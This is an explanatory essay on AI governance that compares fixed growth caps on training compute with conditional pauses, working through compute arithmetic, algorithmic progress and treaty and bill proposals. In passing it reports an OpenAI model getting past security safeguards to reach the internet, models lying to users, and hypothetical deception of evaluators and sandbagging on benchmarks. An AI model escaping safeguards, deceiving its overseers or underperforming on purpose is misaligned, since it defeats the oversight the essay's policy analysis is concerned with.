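# Capping the growth rate of AI or pausing it until alignment is understood

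## What do the two designs require, and how did the argument begin?

A growth cap and a conditional pause are two rules for slowing the development of artificial intelligence. A growth cap lets a measured quantity, such as the computing power used to build an AI system, rise by no more than a fixed percentage each year. A conditional pause halts development of the most capable systems and lifts only when a stated test, called the release condition, has been passed. The test might require that researchers can explain why existing systems behave as they do.

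Both rules apply to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train such a model with software that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on many examples and tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Because the totals are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations (Nardo, 2023, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*). A training run one OOM larger would take 2.8 × 10²⁶.

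AI models can improve through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a training run of the same size can do what previously required one twice as large. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. A rule that limits only raw training compute therefore does not limit algorithmic progress.

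### Why slow down at all

Both rules respond to the worry that AI may become more capable faster than people learn to make it safe. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They can see what it does in a test without knowing why, or whether it would do the same in a situation the tests missed.

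Some people who build frontier models now share this worry publicly. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in a post that AI was becoming harder for humans to understand and control (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). In a passage quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he says he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This is one insider's judgement, but that month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

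The gap could also widen suddenly if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, which is called automated AI research. In its extreme form, recursive self-improvement, each generation of models builds the next without human help. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers a company that has fully automated its AI research and goes as fast as it can. Its median guess is that effective compute would increase about a millionfold, or six orders of magnitude, in the first year. This is speculation, as the author says, but even a small part of that increase would leave researchers little time to study one generation of models before the next arrived. The process would eventually lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

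### One formula for both rules

Let L(t) be the highest value of the measured quantity that a rule allows t years after it starts, and let L₀ be the limit on the first day. Then

L(t) = L₀ × gᵗ

where g is the factor by which the limit grows each year. Under a growth cap, g is a fixed number above 1. Setting g at 1.58 gives growth of 58 per cent a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude, because 10 to the power 0.2 is about 1.58. Under a conditional pause, g equals 1, so the limit stays at L₀ until some date T on which the release condition holds. Nobody can calculate T in advance.

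The designs differ in whether growth continues while the rule is in force, and in whether the limit rises on a fixed schedule or in response to evidence. Under a growth cap, anyone can calculate the 2040 limit on the day the rule is signed, and no discovery about safety, good or bad, will change it. Under a conditional pause, the 2040 limit depends on what researchers have shown by then. They might have to show it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

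A policy can combine features of the two designs. A six-month halt stops growth but ends on a set date. A rule that lets developers move up one step each time they pass a safety test allows growth but makes it depend on evidence. Neither is strictly a growth cap or a conditional pause, though people in the debate often call the first a pause and the second a slowdown.

A pause is also not always the stricter rule. Suppose the limit starts at 100 units under both a growth cap of 58 per cent a year and a pause whose release condition researchers satisfy after three years. After the pause, developers return to growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Nardo gave for early 2023.

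| Years after the start | Growth cap, g = 1.58 | Pause lifted after 3 years, then 0.5 OOMs a year | Pause, condition still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 398 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 316,000 | 100 |

In this invented case, the frontier after a three-year pause catches up with the capped frontier in year five and is about thirty times as large by year ten. The real catch-up could be quicker because of compute overhang, the gap between the compute that exists and the compute that a rule lets developers use. Chip factories would keep working during a pause, and developers could use the accumulated chips as soon as it ended. Anyone who proposes a pause therefore also has to say what rule, if any, applies after T, since the definition of a pause does not settle that.

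The formula also doesn't specify what L measures. Training compute is the simplest candidate. Effective compute would be a better guide to capability but much harder to audit, since someone has to estimate how much compute each new method saves.

### How the dispute arose

Cleo Nardo posted *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers and amateurs discuss the risks of AI. The post proposed that humanity hold the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo took the number from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI, and the form from the Paris climate agreement's target of holding global warming well below 2°C. Nardo liked that the climate target gave governments, companies and individuals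 one clear number, and that everyone knew everyone else knew it. Nardo saw such a number as the start of coordination, with policies to follow. The post deliberately left out policies and an official justification so that people who disagreed about them could still support the target.

Near its end, the post includes an economic argument for the pace. Nardo thought that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so growth above the target would bring little social or economic benefit. This argument does not involve the problem of making AI systems safe.

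The argument began in the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. One reader liked the amount of delay but asked why the target allowed a fixed exponential increase. The reader wondered whether it was meant to relieve pressure in the AI industry, to allow artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) to arrive within present lifetimes, or to look reasonable to policymakers. The commenter preferred a moratorium until "some measure of progress of understanding", and noted that climate targets contain no fixed temperature increase per decade. This is a weakness in the target's analogy with climate policy, since 2°C is a limit on a level and 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is a rate.

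Someone in the thread pointed out that GPT-4 had already exceeded the proposed limit, so the growth cap would have worked as a moratorium until 2029. But from 2029 the cap would have let developers train models beyond GPT-4 regardless of what anyone had learned about safety, while a moratorium would have stayed in force unless understanding had improved.

The underlying disagreement is about what delay is for. If it is meant to give workers, schools and legislatures time to adjust, a fixed timetable is sensible. But a timetable is poorly suited to ensuring that we understand AI systems before building stronger ones, because nobody knows how long that will take. Automated AI research makes the issue more pressing for either purpose. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the six orders in the Redwood Research guess would take thirty years, if the rule covered effective compute and someone could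 enforce it.

Less than two months later, the largest AI company raised the idea of a speed limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out ways for leading developers to coordinate. One was a joint project under major governments. Another was a collective agreement, backed by a new international organisation, that the growth of frontier capability be "limited to a certain rate per year". In the notation above, L would measure capability itself. The essay gave no value for g and no unit for capability, so the proposal was not yet a usable rule. It also called making superintelligence safe an open research question. Advocates of a conditional pause start from the same premise, but the three signatories thought that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance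 regime, which might still fail.

By the end of 2026, versions of both ideas had reached Congress or were on their way there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that Congress set legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline names no yearly percentage, so it is not strictly a growth cap. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it includes safety thresholds for further advances and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would instead pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has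 set its rules. A third proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments use both a limit on growth and a pause to delay superintelligence to 2040. The audience for such plans also changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

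### What each design has to get right

A growth cap requires a quantity to limit, a number for the limit and a way to detect violations. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi writes that computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. A conditional pause requires a condition for ending it that someone can check. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, in criticizing Amodei's plan, say scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They were objecting to the approval of models one by one, but the objection applies equally to a pause whose end depends on the same judgement.

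A workable rule must also improve safety, and delay alone may not do that. The improvement depends on what researchers do with the extra time, and on whether they can learn what they need from existing models or have to study stronger ones.

The two designs can also be compared on stability, meaning whether the limit holds under pressure and what happens if it breaks. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* wanted the cap to allow growth slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The commenter argued that slower growth would let a large compute overhang persist, making it relatively easy for someone to rush ahead and build a far better model than anyone else's. By that reasoning, a pause is more exposed to this risk than a cap because it allows no growth, and the risk increases the longer the pause lasts.

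Finally, the designs need political support, and people doubted from the start that they would get it. Another commenter in the same thread thought that few would accept a ceiling below GPT-4, because every developer without such a model would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. The forum post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* records similar concerns that useful regulation would be difficult or even impossible to pass, and that demanding a wait for safety might alienate the AI researchers whose help the safety work needs.

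## How would a fixed growth cap work from year to year?

The 0.2 target of 2023 is specific enough to work through in numbers. Nardo wrote it as a ceiling on every model in existence:

log₁₀(maximum training FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2022. The logarithm rises by 0.2 each year, which makes the limit grow by 58 per cent. The limit doubles every 18 months (the logarithm of 2, about 0.301, divided by 0.2 is 1.5 years). It rises tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten.

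Actual growth has been much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and calculates that if the trend held, runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. Spending on the largest run could still rise under the cap. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, so a developer who always trained at the limit would spend about 17 per cent more each year.

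The schedule would have allowed GPT-4 on 29 March 2029, six years after OpenAI released it, based on Nardo's estimate of its training compute. A lower estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations moves the date to mid-2028, so a modest disagreement about the size of a training run changes its legal date by about nine months. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the schedule would not have allowed until mid-2035.

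There seem to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the biggest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The schedule does not reach that figure until about 2039.

### The starting point

A government that adopted the target now would probably start from a year later than 2022, so the table applies the same 58 per cent growth to a second baseline, which sets the limit on 1 January 2026 at Grok 4's estimated compute.

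| 1 January | Limit in FLOP, 2022 baseline | Limit in FLOP, 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | no limit yet |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10³¹ |

The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of growth rate. In every year from 2026 on, the later baseline gives a limit about 79 times as high as the 2022 baseline does, a difference equal to nine and a half years of growth under the cap. To reach the same 2040 limit from the 2022 baseline, compute would have to double every year instead of every 18 months.

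A present-day baseline also gives developers a reason to stall. While the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, each year of negotiation raises that baseline by as much as three and a half years of capped growth would. Nardo fixed the baseline at 1 January 2022 so that nobody could gain a looser limit by delaying the talks.

Read literally, a backdated target forbids any model above the limit to exist, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. If negotiators had exempted GPT-4 to win OpenAI's agreement, every later developer would have had to accept a limit that GPT-4 was allowed to exceed. A reader of Nardo's post compared this to nuclear non-proliferation, where the states that already had weapons kept them. Another replied that those states could back the arrangement with embargoes or force, and that owning GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. A 2026 baseline avoids most of this dispute,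 but it means accepting every model that developers have built in the meantime.

The American government has drafted compute limits that rise on a preset timetable. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a draft rule from the last weeks of the Biden administration that capped the computing power exporters could send to countries such as Singapore and Israel. The default cap roughly doubled between 2025 and 2027, or about 42 per cent a year. For data centres that met strict security requirements, the permitted size rose eightfold in two years. The draft explicitly aimed to keep those data centres about 12 months behind the largest clusters, so its limits depended on a forecast of how fast the largest clusters would grow. The figures were only drafts and limited hardware rather than training runs, but officials were evidently willing to set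 yearly growth limits in advance.

### How algorithmic progress weakens the cap

Under a limit on raw training compute, developers can still find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, with a range of two to six. Combined with the 1.58-fold annual growth in physical compute that the cap permits, this would make effective compute grow about 4.8-fold a year. Without the cap, physical compute would grow fivefold a year and effective compute 15-fold.

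GPT-4 used about 16 times the compute that the schedule permitted in March 2023. If the compute needed to match it fell by a factor of three each year while the limit rose by 58 per cent, a developer could have legally trained an equally good model around the end of 2024, more than four years before the schedule would allow a training run as large as GPT-4's.

To hold effective growth to 1.58-fold a year, a regulator would have to cut physical compute by 47 per cent every year (1.58 / 3 = 0.53). After ten years, the largest legal run would be about one six-hundredth the size of the first.

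Some recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) combines models' capability scores with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year. For models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, it is about ninefold, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a much lower figure, equivalent to 1.09-fold a year, which counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale of training.

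| Algorithmic progress a year | Effective growth a year if physical compute grows 1.58-fold | Yearly change in physical compute that holds effective growth to 1.58-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 1.7-fold | +45% |
| 3-fold | 4.8-fold | −47% |
| 6-fold | 9.5-fold | −74% |
| 9-fold | 14-fold | −82% |

Ho and colleagues fitted a model that gives a rough idea of how much a compute cap could slow capability growth. In the model, better algorithms add 0.297 units of capability a year, and each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds another 0.168. Capability grows by about 0.57 units a year if compute grows fivefold each year, and by about 0.37 if a cap limits compute growth to 1.58-fold. The cap would therefore slow capability growth by about a third, if algorithmic progress continued unchanged.

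Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap, because some methods deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade of language models. It attributes 352-fold to replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and training data. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute only 2.6-fold. If later innovations follow the same pattern, developers who have to train smaller models will gain less from each new method. These results come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at the scale of 2023, and may not hold for newer techniques.

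Researchers also need compute to discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the number of operations an innovation takes to develop from the amount of hardware it needs at one time. Some innovations require researchers to train large models, and a cap would delay those. Developing better ways to split work across chips can take few operations but many chips, so a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't stop a company with a large data centre from testing them. A cap would also push researchers towards efficiency, since that would become the main legal route to a better model. A prudent regulator would expect algorithmic progress to slow somewhat but wouldn't rely on it.

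Tadepalli suggests capping efficiency. The paper models a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in chips or human staff. In the model, an explosion requires AI to take over more research tasks and become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. If each doubling of cumulative research effort yields no more than one doubling of efficiency, the explosion cannot happen, however capable the models become. Tadepalli's baseline estimate is 1.07 doublings, so a reduction of about 6 per cent would be enough. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and at the upper end the necessary reduction is 60 per cent. The model also omits researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could by itself prevent an explosion. Enforcing the cap looks even harder than setting it, because an efficiency gain can be a few unpublished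 lines of code, which are easier to hide than a large data centre.

### What else could the rule limit?

Nardo anticipated part of the difficulty and suggested measuring an "effective training footprint". If a developer trains an existing model further, the new model's footprint includes the old one's. If a developer combines several models, the new model's footprint is the sum of theirs. Like effective compute, the footprint accounts for better methods. If a major improvement cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of r, the footprint of any model that uses it is multiplied by r.

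Someone has to work out r, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues imply that r can differ with the size of the training run. Developers would have a strong incentive to keep a new method secret or describe it as minor. They could also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one so that it gains some of the large model's ability. Nardo's list of adjustments, which is explicitly incomplete, has none for distillation.

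Training compute also leaves out capability gained after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that capability increasingly comes from the computing power used to run models and from scaffolding, the software that connects them to tools and to each other. They warn that a rule based on training compute may quickly go out of date. A developer at the limit could let a model work longer on each problem, or have many copies work together, without using more training compute.

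A reader of Nardo's post proposed limiting benchmark results instead of training compute. Developers could raise their average score on a basket of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by no more than a fixed percentage each year. This would limit gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from compute. Nardo liked the idea and compared it to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, but kept the limit on training compute and used the benchmark basket to adjust it.

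The percentage growth in a model's test score doesn't measure how much more dangerous the model has become. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard test has doubled its score, while one that goes from 90 to 95 has gained less than 6 per cent. The reader who proposed the basket soon noticed that developers could put their effort into fields it doesn't cover. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or submit a weak version and keep the strong one for their own research.

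An index that puts many benchmarks on one scale deals with some of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model improved by 6 points a year. A cap on the index would have to be set in points rather than as a percentage. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and if it had chosen other values, the same improvement would be a different percentage.

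In September 2026, a writer on LessWrong proposed slowing AI development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years instead of one. The slowdown would begin as soon as possible and last until developers built superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's plan would similarly spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

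The record score on Epoch's index rose by 12.4 points, from 142.67 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 155.07 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. Epoch's fitted trend line rises by 14.1 points over 2025. Spreading either gain over five years would limit growth to between 2.5 and 2.8 points a year, and spreading it over ten would limit growth to between 1.2 and 1.4. Even 2.8 points a year is less than half the pace before reasoning models.

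Such a limit would be hard to apply. In the data Epoch collected on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.48, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 159.33 to 165.76. That interval is 6.4 points wide, which is more than two years of allowed growth under the loosest limit and about five years under the tightest. In most years a regulator could not tell whether a new model had complied. Averaging over several years would help, but by then the model would be in use. Capability measurement also has deeper problems, which would affect a cap on any index.

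In November 2026 Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist, suggested limiting another quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a floor that models may not go below. A model's perplexity depends on which text evaluators use, and later training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki gave no starting value. He proposed a form of conditional pause, because his limits would stay in place until researchers reached a milestone in understanding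 AI, but a growth cap could use the same measurement.

A rule could also set a minimum time between generations of models. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six generations a year. The wait would not limit how much better each generation could be, so developers could save up improvements for fewer, larger steps.

### Linear growth

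All the compute limits above are exponential, so the permitted addition gets bigger every year. Another LessWrong writer proposed a kind of global central bank for AI that would keep growth linear by letting AI automate another 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. At 0.6 points a year, AI's share would rise from 2 to 50 per cent in 80 years. The writer preferred an economic measure to benchmarks because it seemed the hardest to game and because everyone understands unemployment.

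But economic effects lag behind capabilities. A company could build a very powerful model and use it only for AI research, with hardly any effect on the share of the world economy that AI has automated. Limiting that share could even encourage this, because work for outside customers would count toward the limit and internal research would not. The measure suits a government worried about unemployment much better than one worried about losing control of AI.

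Whether AI progress is linear also depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. Over much the same period, the length of task that the best models complete half the time grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 131 days, according to figures Tadepalli uses from the evaluation group METR. In its report on whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths so that their growth also appears as a roughly straight line.

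For training compute, the difference between linear and exponential growth is large. Suppose the limit starts at 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and rises each year by 58 per cent of that starting amount. In 2036 it would be 3.4 × 10²⁷, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ if it grew exponentially at 58 per cent a year. The linear limit's yearly growth rate would by then have fallen to about 9 per cent. Because capability in Ho and colleagues' model depends on the logarithm of compute, extra compute would contribute less each year.

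### The case for a fixed rate

Because the limits are known in advance, chip makers, power companies and safety researchers can plan around them. Companies and regulators also don't have to argue over whether a model is safe enough.

Under a fixed cap, a government does not have to decide when to restart development. The September 2026 proposal relied on this point, arguing that a pause is hard to time, while a slowdown could start at once and continue. The 0.2 target only partly avoids this decision, because it ends in 2050 and leaves open what follows.

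Meanwhile, people would keep getting better models, which Amodei also wants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. A cap on raw compute might gain about that much time. If the critical level is a thousand times today's effective compute, developers would reach it in about two and a half years at the uncapped rate of 15-fold growth a year, and in just under four and a half at the capped rate of 4.8-fold. The cap would therefore gain almost two years, or only about one if algorithmic progress is sixfold a year.

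Giving society five to ten years to adapt, as Nardo argues for, would require a stricter rule. In a companion post, Nardo based that period partly on the three to six years that students spend at university and the five to ten that employees stay in a job. Effective compute that grows 4.8-fold a year rises about 2,400-fold in five years. People would still face rapid change, so a cap that gave them a settled period would have to limit effective compute or capability. Some readers also doubted that each model needs its own period of adjustment, because a company that starts late can go straight to the newest model, much as developing countries skipped landline telephones. That seems right for any one company's software, but less so for a worker whose skills lose their value several times in a decade.

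### The rate ignores what people learn

The main objection to a fixed rate is that it does not adjust to new evidence about danger. If evaluators found in 2031 that a model at the limit had been deceiving them, and nobody could explain why, the limit would still rise by 58 per cent on 1 January 2032. If researchers instead solved alignment in 2030, the cap would go on delaying useful and safe models for another twenty years. A lower rate would reduce the danger in the first case but worsen the delay in the second.

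Defenders of a cap can reply that the evidence may never be good enough to end a pause, since nobody knows how to tell when it would be safe to resume. A critic of the September proposal answered that a slowdown has the same problem, because nobody knows how to tell whether it is safe to continue either. The critic argued that continuing to scale adds little evidence beyond the fact that nothing terrible has happened so far. This understates what researchers can learn by studying a new model, but a cap doesn't make them learn it before the limit rises again.

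Another reader of the same proposal thought that a slowdown could work only if progress came in steps. Before each step, development would enter a conditional pause, which would last until experts broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing systems.

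## What would a pause stop, and what would end it?

Agreement among experts is one condition for ending a pause. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed several others since 2023, and their proposals differ just as much on what a pause should stop.

The most detailed proposal for a pause comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply only in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence,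 in October 2025. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded that institute, proposes fixed ceilings on computing in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human.

### What developers would have to stop

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many, and GPT-4 took about 28 times as many by Nardo's estimate. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, would be monitored, and could use only methods from an official list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a tighter limit of 10²³ operations, which would stop developers from turning an old frontier model into a much better one.

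People could go on using today's models. But any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. (How inspectors would find the chips is a separate problem.)

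The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Their definition of frontier methods also excludes techniques that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so users could apparently keep finding ways to get better results from existing models.

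The American bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold during the pause, or deploy one they had not yet released. On that description, a company could keep selling a model it had already released but could not retrain it. If users found that the model gave useful advice on making a biological weapon, the company could withdraw it or filter its answers, but could not legally train it to refuse unless the final text made an exception.

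Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also pointed to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models already lie to their users, so a literal reading of the ban on deception could outlaw much of what is now on sale. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar also includes AI that develops new AI in place of humans among the capabilities the bill would halt at once.

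Separately from the pause, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued in early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Under the new wording, a system that only equalled people in most domains would not meet the first part of the definition.

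Under the bill, individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. The bill is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

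The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit much less. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but contains no limit on compute, no list of dangerous capabilities and no penalties. Developers could keep training larger models as long as they could plausibly claim the next one would fall short of superintelligence. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. The MIRI draft and the American bill deal with this by stopping developers at a measurable point that their drafters hope is well short of superintelligence.

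Aguirre's ceilings are the most permissive of the numerical limits. He would start with a maximum of 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. He would also limit how fast a system can run to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit would restrain capability gained after training, which a limit on training compute does not cover. Development below both ceilings would continue under regulation, and much of the industry could work as before. The strictest legal liability would apply to systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

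### Three kinds of release condition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. No major laboratory stopped. If they had, the six-month minimum would have ended in September 2023 whether or not the protocols were finished. By contrast, a pause that ends only when researchers meet a condition, such as understanding alignment, could last for decades.

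Release conditions fall into three kinds:

- An institutional condition requires a body or a set of rules to exist.
- A scientific condition requires experts to agree that they understand the problem and can solve it.
- A risk-based condition requires the estimated probability of a catastrophe to fall below a stated number.

| Proposal | Who decides | What would end the halt | Kind of condition |
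|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Possible conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | Mostly scientific, partly institutional |
| American bill, pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | Institutional |
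| American bill, permanent ban | Congress | New legislation | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Scientific, plus public consent |
| Aguirre's ceilings | Governments where AI systems run | No stated condition; governments may adjust the ceilings | None for the ceilings; close to risk-based for licences below them |

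The pause in the American bill could end without any advance in alignment. Suppose the bill became law in 2027, and by the end of 2028 the department had filled its posts and published rules on testing and security. Developers could then apply for charters, even if alignment researchers knew no more than they did in 2027. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Developers would submit plans before development and seek approval before public release.

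The rules could demand strong evidence of safety, and the sponsors say that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop them. A cautious secretary might also refuse every charter until researchers made progress. But the protection would then come from the licensing system that follows the pause, and a president who disliked the law could appoint a secretary who staffed the department quickly and wrote lenient rules. Conversely, if Congress refused to fund the department, or a court struck down its rules, the pause would continue even if researchers had solved alignment.

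People can check whether an institutional condition has been met, which is an advantage. A department has a budget, a staff list and published regulations, so a court could settle a dispute over whether it is "fully staffed". A dispute over whether scientists broadly agree is much harder to settle, because the Statement on Superintelligence does not say which scientists count, how many must agree, or who would ask them. The statement also requires public buy-in, which makes its condition stricter, because voters could refuse a system that every expert considered safe.

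The MIRI draft is somewhat more specific. It describes a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which an outsider could at least look for and which is harder to fake than a declaration of confidence. But Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, and they suggest that world leaders may want to add unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability to the list of problems to solve first. Each addition would make the end of the halt depend less on safety research and more on politics.

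None of these proposals states a level of risk at which a halt would end. Aguirre comes closest, with a licensing system that has stricter requirements for more capable systems. Developers of the least capable would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before starting development. He gives no figure in his main provisions. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that nuclear regulators and others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, a risk-based condition would need a figure below 0.1 per cent. Such a condition would define exactly how much safety is enough, which the other kinds do not, but it depends on someone being able to estimate the probability credibly.

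### Why the ceiling has to fall

A fixed compute ceiling would not pause AI progress, because it does not limit algorithmic progress. At Epoch AI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute under the ceiling would grow by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice the rate Nardo proposed for a growth cap.

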